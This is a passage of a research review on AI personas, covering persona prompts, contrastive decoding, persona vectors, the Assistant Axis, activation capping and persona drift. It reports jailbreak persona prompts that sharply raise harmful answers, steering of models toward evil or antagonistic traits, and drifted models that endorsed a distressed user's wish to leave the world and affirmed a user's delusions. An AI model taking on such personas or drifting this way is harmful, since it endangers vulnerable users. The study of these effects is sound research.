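In a second experiment, the models played 1,322 real survey respondents and listed four words to describe each US party's supporters. The chat models were generally better at this. Most base models kept writing after the four words, sometimes adding new tasks. The chat models' words also revealed the persona's party more clearly, which in most cases brought them closer to the human answers, but they were too positive and less extreme than people's words. Lyman and colleagues conclude that neither kind of model is always better, and they note earlier evidence that chat models are easier to steer towards personas with unusual combinations of attitudes.

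### Turning up a system prompt

If a chat model's default character is too strong, a researcher can amplify the effect of the persona prompt. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, do this by contrastive decoding. At each token, they run the model once with the persona prompt and once with a default prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant". Each run gives every possible token a logit, a score that the model normally converts into a probability. They then combine the two sets of logits:

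z = z_persona + α(z_persona − z_default)

With α = 0, the model follows the persona prompt as usual. A higher α boosts tokens that the persona prompt made more likely and suppresses those it made less likely.

Suppose there are only two possible next words, one rude and one polite. The rude word has a probability of 0.02 under the default prompt and 0.20 under the persona prompt. The persona prompt therefore raises its odds from 0.0204 to 0.25, a factor of 12.25. Setting α to 1 applies that factor once more, giving odds of 3.06 and a probability of 0.75. With α = 2, the probability is 0.97. Jun and colleagues used the same principle to bring out the immoral parts of a villain's profile.

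Dong and colleagues tested five chat models, partly on the steerability benchmark by Miehling and colleagues. The table shows the upward and downward shifts combined, as a share of the scale, which is roughly the inducible range.

| Model | One statement, α = 0 | One statement, α = 2 | Five statements, α = 0 | Five statements, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
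| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

Contrastive decoding widened the range in every model. But adding four more statements to an ordinary prompt widened it more, and contrastive decoding roughly doubles the computation, so it makes sense to try a fuller description first. Using both worked best. A breakdown for the two smaller Qwen models shows that nearly all the gain on personality dimensions came from lowering traits, where a persona is more likely to conflict with the assistant character.

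The method had its largest effect on personas meant to be incompetent. When told to act as a student who is bad at maths, Qwen 2.5 14B still got 91 percent of the problems right, but with α = 2 it got only 11 percent right. Its accuracy as a good student also fell, from 92.5 to 75.5 percent, so some of the drop was a general loss of accuracy. Real weak students also don't get nearly everything wrong. Kang and colleagues consider a believable lack of knowledge one of the hardest things for both base and chat models to simulate.

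Setting α too high can also make a character crude. In a test of assistants that should answer questions only in their own field, Llama 3.1 8B accepted 98.9 percent of suitable questions at α = 0 but 43.9 percent at α = 2. Replacing the default prompt with one describing the exact fault to avoid, an assistant that answers everything, kept acceptance at 97.1 percent but led to fewer correct refusals. The equivalent for a personality trait would be contrasting an extremely disagreeable persona with an extremely agreeable one. Dong and colleagues didn't try this, and they tested no base models.

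### Variety and accuracy of targeting

A model can produce a wide variety of people and still be unable to produce the one a researcher asks for. It can also hit a requested profile every time with what is essentially the same character. For a target level t and scores x from repeated samples, the average squared error is

average of (x − t)² = (average of x − t)² + variance of x

If the target for agreeableness is 1.5, a chat model that scores 2.5 in every sample has a mean squared error of 1.0. A base model whose scores average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1.2 has a mean squared error of 1.44. The base model's error is larger, even though its average matches the target, because the scores of its individual characters vary.

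Inducible range hides this difference because it compares medians. If scores are roughly symmetrical, the base model in this example would appear to reach lower agreeableness than the chat model, even though many of its characters aren't very disagreeable. Studies should therefore report the spread of scores on the trait that the prompt sets. Variety in other respects, such as the characters' jobs, opinions and ways of speaking, is desirable, and base models have their clearest advantage there.

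Contrastive decoding, one method for improving simulations, should improve targeting but probably reduces variety, since it concentrates probability on the tokens most typical of the persona. Dong and colleagues set the sampling temperature to 0, which makes the model always choose the most probable token, so their experiments don't measure any loss of variety.

Tandem models might offer a better compromise if the chat model chose the candidate that best fits a target profile. Success would depend on how often the base model writes a suitable line. If 5 percent of its lines are hostile enough, the chance that 8 candidates include at least one is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34 percent. With 50 candidates, it is 92 percent. The chat model would also have to choose the hostile line, and the same training that makes its own villains milder could bias it towards milder candidates.

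## Personas inside the network, before and after chat training

A base model can do badly on questionnaires, scenarios and role-play just because it misinterprets the prompt. Measurements inside the network partly avoid this problem. Researchers can find an internal pattern associated with a trait, add it while the model generates text, and see whether the trait appears without any persona prompt. If the pattern produces the trait in both a base model and the chat model made from it, post-training hasn't removed the trait.

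### Computing a persona vector

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. After each layer, it has a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. A persona vector is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced a method for extracting persona vectors from chat models in 2025, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues adapted it for base models. For the trait "evil", they proceed as follows.

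1. They write five pairs of descriptions, each with one character who wants to cause harm and one who wants to help, and have the model continue the same 20 situations under each description.
2. GPT-4.1-mini scores every continuation from 0 to 100 for how well it expresses the intended character and for coherence. The researchers keep only those that score above 50 on both.
3. At one chosen layer, they average the activations over the tokens of each remaining continuation, then over all the continuations on each side.
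4. They subtract the harmless average from the evil one. The difference is the persona vector.

Suppose a network had only three activations per token, with an average of (2, 5, 1) for evil continuations and (2, 1, 4) for harmless ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the persona vector, (0, 4, −3), which has a length of 5. The subtraction mostly cancels out what the two sets share, such as topic and grammar.

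To steer the model, the researchers add the vector back at the same layer while it generates text:

h ← h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the list of activations for the current token, v is the persona vector, ‖v‖ is its length, μ is the typical length of an activation list at that layer, and c sets the strength of the push. If μ is 10 and c is 0.5, the push has length 5, so (6, 2, 5) becomes (6, 6, 2) in the example.

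Moskvoretskii and colleagues used a strength of 0.5 for three of their four traits, so each push was half as long as the activations. A push that strong could damage the text in ways that a judge mistakes for a trait. To check for this, they also tried random vectors of the same length and vectors computed after shuffling the evil and harmless labels. Neither had much effect, and the real vectors changed the trait scores three to ten times as much as these controls did.

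To suit base models, the situations are unfinished sentences about the character Alex, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet". The situations used to test the vector don't describe him, so any malice must come from the vector or the model's defaults.

### Traits early in pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor) in 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B. Usable trait vectors first appeared about 0.22 percent of the way through pretraining, after roughly 13 billion tokens. The traits may form earlier, because the method only works once a model can write coherent sentences.

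After 21 billion tokens of training, the model continued a sentence about how Alex would deal with business competitors. Without steering, it wrote that he would produce things nobody else could, but with the evil vector it wrote that he would have to kill his competitors. Humour was much weaker at this stage, perhaps because writing jokes requires more skill than writing threats.

The early vectors pointed in rather different directions from the final ones. The cosine similarity between the earliest vectors and those from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated. The early vectors could still steer the finished chat model towards the same traits.

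A trait therefore doesn't seem to correspond to one exact direction. The researchers found further evidence when they extracted evil vectors from three kinds of text: descriptions of Alex, dialogues in which he speaks, and short stories. The similarity between any two of these vectors was below 0.5, yet each raised evil scores on the other kinds of text. The table shows the increases, on a scale from 0 to 100, for the base model at the end of pretraining.

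| Source of the vector | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Dialogues | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| Stories | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |

These averages are modest for such strong steering. The individual increases varied widely, with standard deviations of 18 to 35 points, so steering probably made a minority of the continuations very evil and left most nearly unchanged.

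The format mattered more when the researchers first prompted for evil text. In the description format, 72 percent of pairs passed the filter, compared with 28 percent for stories and 14 percent for dialogues. A plain third-person description may therefore also be a good way to give a base model a persona in other experiments.

Vectors from the base model still steered Olmo 3 after all its post-training. This supports the persona selection model's claim that characters exist before post-training and survive it. The result was less clear for Apertus 8B, another open model. Vectors for evil taken after the first 2 trillion of its 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on its chat version, although those for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly still worked.

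### The assistant among 275 roles

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped where the assistant character lies among all the characters that a model can play, which single traits don't show. They studied three chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, from accountants and jesters to ghosts and hive minds, and wrote five system prompts for each. In every role, the models answered the same 240 questions, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work.

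A judge model removed answers that didn't express the role and separated full role-play from answers in which the model still called itself an AI. The researchers averaged the activations in each group to get 377 to 463 role vectors per model. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Four directions captured 70 percent of the variation between roles in Gemma, compared with 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

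The main direction was very similar in all three models. Fantastical or bohemian characters such as bards, ghosts and tricksters were at one end, and consultants, analysts and reviewers were at the other. The models' default voice was only 3 percent of the full range from the professional end, but it was much closer to the middle on the next nine directions.

Lu and colleagues defined an Assistant Axis, which runs from the average of all fully played roles to the default assistant. It points in nearly the same direction as the main component but is easier to reproduce in other models, where the main component might be something else.

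When the same analysis was run on 240 traits instead of roles, the main direction ran from calm and conscientious to impulsive and edgy in Gemma and Qwen, and from agreeable to antagonistic in Llama. These directions roughly match conscientiousness and agreeableness, the two Big Five traits that post-training raises most reliably on questionnaires and in TRAIT scenarios.

An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant on this axis, so it doesn't measure hostility. The main direction also depends on the list of roles, and a list with fewer ghosts and more criminals might have produced a different direction.

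### The same directions in a base model

Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis on the base version of Gemma 2 27B to find out whether these directions exist before post-training. The base model's first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat model. The base and chat vectors for individual roles had a similarity above 0.99.

However, the base model didn't write any of the text. The researchers recorded its activations as it processed the chat model's answers. The result therefore shows that the two models represent the same characters in almost the same way, but not that the base model would write those characters if prompted, or make them equally extreme. It also leaves out any character that the chat model refused to play or toned down. The 0.99 may be less impressive than it looks, because all the role vectors probably share a large component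 unrelated to any particular role.

Steering gives more direct evidence. Lu and colleagues took the Assistant Axis from two chat models and applied it to their base versions, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. The base models completed openings that don't say who is speaking, such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times for each opening and steering strength.

Steering towards the assistant produced more speakers who were therapists or consultants and fewer with a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also called themselves friendly, kind or helpful more often. Gemma's speakers mentioned fewer extraverted and neurotic traits, and Llama's mentioned fewer traits related to openness.

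On TRAIT, chat models likewise tended to be more agreeable, less extraverted and less open than base models. Steering reproduced part of this difference without any training, though extraversion fell in only one model and openness only in the other. Post-training may therefore create the assistant partly by selecting a kind of helpful professional that the base model can already write.

### Steering away from the assistant

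Steering a chat model away from the assistant end of the axis made it more likely to take on another identity. Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked the models questions like "What is your name?" Without steering, the models often played these roles but still identified themselves as an AI. For instance, Qwen, in the role of an economist, answered that Alibaba had developed it. After some steering, it answered that it was born in São Paulo.

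Steering the three models away from the assistant character affected them differently. Qwen tended to invent a human life for itself, Gemma more often took on a nonhuman identity, and Llama did both about equally. Stronger steering often produced a mystical, theatrical voice, whatever the role. Weakening the assistant character therefore doesn't simply restore the variety of a base model, and too much steering can replace the assistant's voice with another dominant one.

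The researchers also used prompts that assign a persona likely to help with harmful requests, such as an extremist or a corrupt tutor. The three models gave harmful answers to at most 4.5 percent of the questions without a persona, and to between 65.3 and 88.5 percent with one. A prompt alone can therefore change a chat model's behaviour a great deal, although these prompts came from a dataset of jailbreaks and ordinary persona prompts would probably have less effect. Steering towards the assistant lowered the rate considerably, usually because the models gave a harmless answer rather than refusing.

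### Drift towards other characters

Researchers can also use the same axis to track a model's persona during a conversation. Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. Other language models played the users, and each conversation lasted up to 15 turns. The chat models had no persona prompt, so any drift was away from their default character.

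The models stayed close to the assistant persona when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. This happened in all three models, whichever of the three language models played the user.

Much of this drift seems to follow the user's latest message. From that message alone, the researchers could predict 53 to 77 percent of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far it moved from its previous position. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the model near the assistant, while emotional confessions and demands to describe its inner experience moved it away. A conversation can therefore drift because the user's messages change, even if the model has little tendency of its own to keep moving. But the user's messages also depend on the model's earlier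 replies, so the two influences are hard to separate.

The researchers tested whether distance from the assistant persona matters for safety by giving Qwen and the other models a role in the first turn and asking a harmful question in the second. The further the first reply was from the assistant persona, the more often the second reply was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Some of the long conversations also led to harmful replies without any jailbreak. Llama eventually endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, and Qwen told a user with growing delusions that they were a pioneer.

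Lu and colleagues reduced such behaviour with activation capping, which prevents the activations from moving too far from the assistant:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 3 and the model is at 1, the formula moves it up by 2. If the model is at 4, the formula changes nothing. Capping several layers at once reduced harmful answers to the jailbreak prompts by nearly 60 percent without lowering overall scores on tests of ability. The researchers chose the layers and the value of τ using these same tests, so the benefit may be somewhat smaller on other tests.

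Capping probably also narrows the range of characters a model can play convincingly. In one conversation, Qwen was prompted to act as a broker of insider information. With capping, it still accepted the role but suggested ethical alternatives to its clients, much like the unfaithful actor Marks and colleagues describe.

The uncapped broker drifted the other way. Questions about the character's past moved the model further from the assistant, while requests for explanations brought it back. After enough explanations, it refused to help with a fake passport in half of repeated runs, though it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions. A persona can therefore fade when its tasks resemble ordinary assistant work. None of these conversations involved a base model, so it is unclear whether a base model drifts for the same reasons.

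### Role-play and storytelling

If the assistant character plays the other roles, some trace of it should remain in the network during role-play. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for such traces in the chat model Gemma 3 4B. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The model answered as itself, played one of four personas (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog) or wrote a story about a character.

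The assistant shared many active features with the role-played personas but very few with the story characters. At the early layer, for example, 30 features were clearly present in both the assistant and role-play, but only one was present in both the assistant and stories.

They also found a few features that bring out the assistant when amplified. One made the model comment on how it would portray a character instead of speaking as that character. In the middle and later layers, this kind of feature was partly active during role-play but inactive in stories.

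This supports the view that a chat model in role-play is an assistant playing a part, and it suggests that asking for a story could produce a wider range of personalities. A chat model might write a crueller character in a story than it would play under "You are a cruel person", because the story involves less of the assistant. Danilov and colleagues didn't test this, and none of their personas was hostile. Their evidence about features that bring out the assistant is also limited, since they found only eight at the early layer, five at the middle one and two at the later one.

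Other features distinguished both role-play and stories from the detached assistant. The researchers call the state that role-play and stories share Immersive Simulation Mode. The assistant sometimes entered this state without a persona prompt when a user expressed strong emotion, and then behaved in a bizarre, theatrical way. Gemma switched immediately, while Llama 3.1 8B shifted over several turns. The researchers suggest that this change is the feature-level form of drift along the Assistant Axis.

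### Antagonistic and careless chat models

Steering can also test whether a chat model can still express the unpleasant end of a Big Five trait. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for both ends of each trait and tested them on Llama 3 8B Instruct with about 90 situational questions per trait. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5 for the intended trait. Answers averaged 4.75 with the antagonistic vector and 4.80 with the careless one, so post-training had not removed either kind of character.

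Prompts did nearly as well as steering, which Feng and colleagues present as overcoming the limits of prompting. They tested two prompts, a single adjective and a longer portrait of the trait, and added each method's scores at the two ends of agreeableness. The totals were 9.72 for the adjective and 9.68 for the portrait. Since neither end can exceed 5, both prompts must have scored at least 4.68 on antagonism. By the same reasoning, both scored at least 4.24 on carelessness. Steering therefore confirms that the range exists in this model but doesn't extend it much.

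Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct was less flexible. The next table shows how strongly its answers expressed four traits, on a scale from 0 to 100, as Feng and colleagues increased the vector's strength.

| Trait | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Nervous | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Solitary | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
| Self-interested | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

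This model was hardly ever careless by default, but steering made it almost completely careless. Steering barely increased self-interest, which is Feng and colleagues' term for low agreeableness. They attribute the small increase to safety training. That is plausible, although their definition of the trait is fairly mild: being competitive, sceptical and direct, and putting personal goals first.

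The method may also be at fault. A persona vector comes from text that the model wrote in character, so if a model won't write selfish answers when prompted, the vector may not capture selfishness well. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which covers 53 traits, gives a possible example. Evil behaved like an ordinary persona direction in one model, but in another it was tied to safety behaviour and the standard method failed to recover it. So if a model can't be steered towards a trait, that is weak evidence that the trait is gone.

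Vectors might also help produce profiles that combine several traits, which are hard to set with questionnaire prompts. Feng and colleagues kept an outgoing vector constant in Qwen and varied a compassionate one. Agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion changed by less than 2 points. But this combination is easy, because both traits are pleasant and often occur together. The vectors for nervous and careless characters pointed in partly similar directions, so a nervous but careful character might be harder to produce.

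### Supervised fine-tuning or preference training

Results appear to conflict on which stage of post-training changes a model's personality. On TRAIT, nearly all the change in the Tulu 2 models happened during SFT. In Olmo 3 7B, SFT weakened only the effect of the impolite vector. The evil and sycophantic vectors weakened during DPO, and the final reinforcement learning made little further difference. Role-play results from a larger Olmo model also point to DPO, the stage at which it became much worse at portraying immoral characters.

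TRAIT records which answers a model chooses without a persona, while the steering test measures how much a trait increases when researchers steer the model toward it. Without steering, the Olmo 3 base model scored less than 2 out of 100 for evil on every kind of text. SFT could hardly have lowered that score, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about when a model's default character becomes kinder.

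The step from the base model to SFT is also harder to interpret than the later ones, because both the training and the format changed. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested the base model with sentences about Alex and the post-trained models with ordinary chat questions. The change of format might explain why the evil vector appeared to gain strength at SFT. The researchers suggest that evil is easier to extract from chat models, but this can't explain the transfer test, in which every vector came from the base model. The format stayed the same from SFT to DPO, so the drop at DPO is more convincing.

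*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against the idea that DPO caused that drop by making models less responsive to personas in general. The researchers gave models two-option questions along with a persona, changed one of its attributes, such as tolerance for risk, and measured how much the log odds of the first option changed. The 57 attributes covered demographics, values, psychology and daily habits. Base and post-trained models received the same text to complete, with four worked examples.

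Suppose a model gives the first option a probability of 0.8 with a risk-taking persona and 0.5 with a cautious one. The odds are 4 and 1, so the log odds are 1.39 and 0, and the persona effect is the difference, 1.39. If further training doubled every such effect, a single multiplier of 2 would describe the change, but no single multiplier would fit well if training strengthened the effects of some attributes and weakened those of others.

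The table shows the prediction error left after fitting the best single multiplier, as a percentage of the error from assuming that training changed nothing.

| Model | Base to SFT | SFT to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 63% | 31% |
| Olmo 3 | 97% | 27% |
| Tulu 3 | 64% | 22% |

SFT changed the persona effects unevenly. In Olmo 3 it strengthened most of them but weakened those of gender. DPO mostly scaled them all by a similar factor, and in Olmo 3 it made them about 1.8 times as large. Part of this increase may have come from DPO making the model more confident in all its answers, which would enlarge every difference in log odds. Either way, DPO didn't make Olmo 3 less responsive to ordinary personas, so the weaker effect of the evil vector is probably specific to harmful traits.

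The most likely explanation is that SFT largely sets the default character and DPO then limits how far a model will go towards a harmful one. But the evidence comes from different models, and differences in their training data may matter as much as the training stage. The Tulu 2 preference data contained little signal about personality, and DPO might have changed the default scores too if the data had penalized hostile answers. Zhou and colleagues tested attributes such as values and habits rather than villainy, so their results don't directly show what DPO does to hostile personas.

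Olmo 3 would be a good model for settling the question because its training stages are public. Researchers could run TRAIT on the base, SFT and DPO versions, once without a persona and once with a dark one, and apply the same evil vector to each version. If the default scores fell at SFT and the dark-persona scores fell at DPO, both sets of findings would be correct for what was measured. If both scores fell at DPO, the conflict would more likely come from differences between the Tulu 2 and Olmo 3 training data.

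## Whether an assigned profile lasts through a conversation

The term "persona drift" covers two kinds of change. In the first, a model told to be an anxious introvert gradually goes back to sounding like a calm, helpful assistant. In the second, a model with no assigned persona stops sounding like the assistant and starts sounding, for example, mystical or desperate. The first matters more for persona prompting because it limits how long a prompt can sustain an unusual profile. The second shows that the assistant character isn't entirely stable either.

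### From an assigned profile back to the assistant

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Llama 2-Chat 70B, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. To check whether a copy still followed its prompt, they went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question and scored the new answer with a short program. For the prompt "Always reply in French", for example, the program estimated how likely the answer was to be in French.

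Over 200 conversations, the copies followed their own prompts less and less and gradually began to follow their partner's instead. Only one of the five categories of prompt described a character. The others covered things like languages and answer formats, so the result applies more to instructions in general than to personality.

*Persistent Personas?* provides more direct evidence about traits. Seven chat models played eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The researchers cut each conversation off at ten points and interviewed the model about its Big Five traits at each one. As the conversations got longer, the scores moved from the character's profile towards the model's default profile without a persona. The persona description stayed in the input throughout, since every conversation fitted in the model's context window.

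The scores moved more when users asked for ordinary help, such as recipes and travel plans, than when they asked about the character's life. The characters also refused harmful requests more often as the conversation went on, which again brought them closer to the default.

In a 2026 experiment, researchers compared ways of lowering openness in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct over 15 turns. A system prompt lowered it at first, but the score then returned towards the model's usual level. A trained adapter (a small set of changes added to the model's weights) and activation capping both kept openness low throughout. Each setting had only two runs of ten conversations, and the researchers didn't match the methods for strength, so a stronger prompt might have lasted longer.

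The adapter's success doesn't explain why the prompt's effect faded, because an adapter differs from a prompt in two ways. It affects every token equally, however long the conversation gets, and it changes the default that the model would return to.

### Strong profiles fade and weak ones stay

*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested whether strong profiles last as well as weak ones. Seven chat models played people with strong, moderate or weak symptoms of ADHD in 18-turn conversations with a neutral listener. The models filled in a symptom questionnaire about themselves, and three judge models filled in the observer version. Both versions give scores from 0 to 36. The table shows how the scores changed between turns 6 and 18.

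| Assigned symptoms | Change in self-report | Change in observer rating |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | +0.20 | −3.50 |
| Moderate | 0.00 | −2.40 |
| Weak | +0.18 | +0.19 |

The models kept describing themselves as inattentive but acted less and less that way. Repeating the questionnaire alone would not have revealed this change. Self-descriptions may also drift eventually, as they did in the Big Five interviews over much longer conversations.

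Observer ratings also barely moved when the model had no persona, rising by 0.40. Weak profiles may last partly because they are already close to the assistant's normal behaviour. When models wrote a single account of their working day, observers gave the weak profile an average of 0.35 and the default 2.19. A model that went back to its default would hardly change either score. By the same reasoning, an extremely agreeable persona should last longer than an extremely disagreeable one, but none of the ADHD studies tests this.

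Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, found that simulated students' assigned profiles again faded in open conversation with a friend. The fading shrank by up to 97 percent when fixed questions kept bringing up lectures, group work and homework.

The researchers credit the recurring questions, which gave the student regular occasions to be distracted or restless. But the fixed questions also replaced the chat model that had played the friend. The students' profiles may have faded in open conversation partly because the students were imitating an attentive friend.

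### Which reminders help

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested reminders in 1,200 conversations. Four chat models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with strong or moderate ADHD symptoms. Each conversation had 28 messages, half of them from the student. Judge models scored each block of four messages on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 in the first block to 7.6 in the last.

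Some reminders repeated the full persona description, while others were two sentences telling the model to remember its persona. They came either after the second, fourth and sixth blocks or whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from its starting value. In another condition, a separate model identified which symptoms had become too weak or too strong and wrote a specific correction. Each reminder stayed in the student model's context for only one reply.

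| Reminder | Timing | Reduction in rate of decline | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 7.6 |
| Two sentences | Fixed | 22% | 10.9 |
| Two sentences | After drift | 27% | 10.6 |
| Full description | Fixed | 35% | 13.2 |
| Full description | After drift | 38% | 12.9 |
| Specific correction | After drift | 87% | 18.9 |

The content of a reminder mattered more than its timing. Reminders that used the full description worked better than those that used the two sentences, but reminding the model only after it drifted was not reliably better than reminding it on a fixed schedule.

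The effects were also brief. On the fixed schedule, the average score rose by 0.82 points from one block to the next when the full description appeared between them, and fell by 5.19 points when it didn't. The second figure includes the steep initial decline, but the difference still suggests that the model could return to the persona and then quickly stopped acting on it. Giving five reminders instead of three helped only slightly.

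The 87 percent figure overstates how well the specific corrections worked, because it covers only the period after the second block. The control conversations had already lost roughly 8 of their 20 points by then. An earlier first reminder might therefore help, but no condition included one. The corrections also drew on the judges' ratings of the same 18 symptoms that made up the final score, so they may have led the student to display what the judges were looking for without making the student more convincing.

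### From the assistant to something else

In the conversations Lu and colleagues tracked, chat models stayed close to the assistant character while helping with code. But in *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a change after long coding sessions. They copied a real 1,242-turn session at 12 points and asked 23 chat models unrelated questions, such as "What's your favorite programming language?"

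For comparison, the models answered the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length. One model, for example, said it had no preferences when asked after the filler, but named Python when asked after the coding session. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the usual assistant. For 17 of the 23 models, the average score was at least 0.30 lower after the coding session than after the filler.

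This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because Lu and colleagues measured activations while the models were coding, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask personal questions. In a wider test on 57 sessions, the change was already present at the first measurement and then declined slightly. Compaction, in which the software condenses earlier parts of a session to save space, hardly affected it. Shuffled text and text from unrelated sessions produced similar shifts, so models seem to respond quickly to this kind of material without needing a long shared history.

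The size of the effect is uncertain. The main judge found an average gap of 0.165 across the 57 sessions, but other judges disagreed even about whether the gap was positive or negative. In the comparison of 23 models, every model read a session that Claude had written, so some may have copied Claude's manner. A later test found large differences between recent models, with a gap of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6.

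Naming a favourite language is also only a mild departure from the assistant character, and the models still usually identified themselves as AI assistants. Ding and colleagues restored the usual answers by inserting a short exchange. This result is less impressive because the exchange included the statement "You don't have aesthetic preferences", which nearly answers the question about a favourite language.

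The researchers who ran the openness experiment also reproduced a stronger example, an earlier finding that Gemma 3 27B's answers become increasingly frustrated over eight turns when it can't solve a problem. One answer included the words "Help. I am tired." An adapter that lowered neuroticism reduced the frustration. A chat model's neuroticism can therefore rise considerably without any persona prompt.

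### When models talk to each other

Ko and Geiping use the term "attractor" for the model-specific style that two copies of a chat model reach by the end of a long conversation. They also paired different models and measured how far each one moved towards its partner's usual endpoint. For example, if model A ends at 0 on a line when it talks to itself, model B ends at 10 when it talks to itself, and A ends at 4 when it talks to B, then A has moved four tenths of the way, so its pull towards B is 0.4.

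The average pull was 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano, so some models are much easier to influence than others. Chance probably inflates these figures. If a model's conversation with itself happens to end unusually far from the other models, its next conversation will tend to end closer to them, even if its partner has no influence.

Ratings of specific traits give clearer evidence of a partner's influence. Claude Haiku scored 0.33 out of 1 for commenting on the conversation itself, compared with 0.12 for Qwen 3.5. Haiku's partners also made such comments more often with Haiku than with copies of themselves.

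Assigned opinions sometimes faded too. Ko and Geiping gave each model a side in a debate and had it report its position after every turn. The Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to become more neutral whichever side they had, while Grok 4.1 kept an extreme position. GPT became more supportive of the proposal when it was assigned to oppose it. A conversation can therefore weaken an assigned position while also spreading one model's habits to another.

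### Why profiles drift

Li and colleagues suspected that models' attention to the system prompt weakens as a conversation goes on. When a model chooses a token, its attention mechanism gives different weights to the earlier tokens. In Llama 2 7B, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed fairly constant within a reply but dropped from one turn to the next. On its own, this shows only that attention drops as the model follows the prompt less closely. But artificially increasing attention to the prompt made models follow it more reliably, which suggests that the drop in attention is at least part of the cause.

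Fading attention can explain why a persona weakens, but not what replaces it. A return to the model's trained default accounts for why the Big Five scores move towards the no-persona profile and why weak ADHD profiles barely change.

Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, separated the effect of the prompt from the effect of conversation length. The study began with a fault in Paul, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. The software kept the conversation history but included Paul's description in the system prompt only on the first turn. After some automated status checks, the agent treated Paul as someone else.

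In experiments that reproduced the fault, 37 of 40 sessions failed in this or a related way. None of 20 sessions failed when the description was present on every turn. A single status check was enough to cause the failure, and 15 checks didn't make it more likely, so the failure didn't build up gradually as the conversation got longer. Putting the description back restored the Paul persona in all 10 sessions where this was tested.

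The conversation history was sometimes enough to preserve the persona. After talking with a person in a conversation full of references to Paul, none of 20 agents lost the identity when the description disappeared. However, of 18 agents that seemed in normal conversation to have recovered after a failure, 17 still identified primarily as Claude when asked who was speaking.

This is good evidence that a chat model can revert to its default when the prompt no longer supports the persona. However, the evidence concerns identity rather than traits, and the agent still had a long system prompt from the coding software, which may have encouraged it to act as the assistant.

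Models also imitate the other speaker. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) changed how two models in a conversation see its history. They kept the words and their order the same, but labelled each line a model received as either its own or its partner's. Drift fell in all three models they tested, and human checkers no longer found one model mirroring the other. Since the relabelling didn't shorten the conversation, distance from the prompt can't fully explain drift.

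Imitation of a conversation partner doesn't explain the results of *Persistent Personas?* very well, because the user messages in that study were prepared questions and requests. But a model can also imitate its own earlier replies, such as a recipe it gave in the assistant's voice.

These explanations can all be true at once. A prompt may lose influence, a chat model may tend towards its trained default, and its conversation partner may influence it in another direction. The open ADHD conversations can't separate the last two effects, because the partner was also a chat model, acting as an attentive listener, so moving towards the partner would look much like moving towards the default.

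### The missing base-model control

Giving a base model and its chat version the same hostile character would help separate these explanations. Both would receive the same two sets of prepared messages, one from a polite speaker and one from a rude speaker.

| Main cause of drift | Expected in the chat model | Expected in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Fading attention | Persona weakens as its description recedes | Persona weakens similarly, with no fixed destination |
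| Trained default | Moves towards its no-persona profile with either speaker | No consistent movement |
| Imitation | Becomes politer with the polite speaker and ruder with the rude one | Same pattern |

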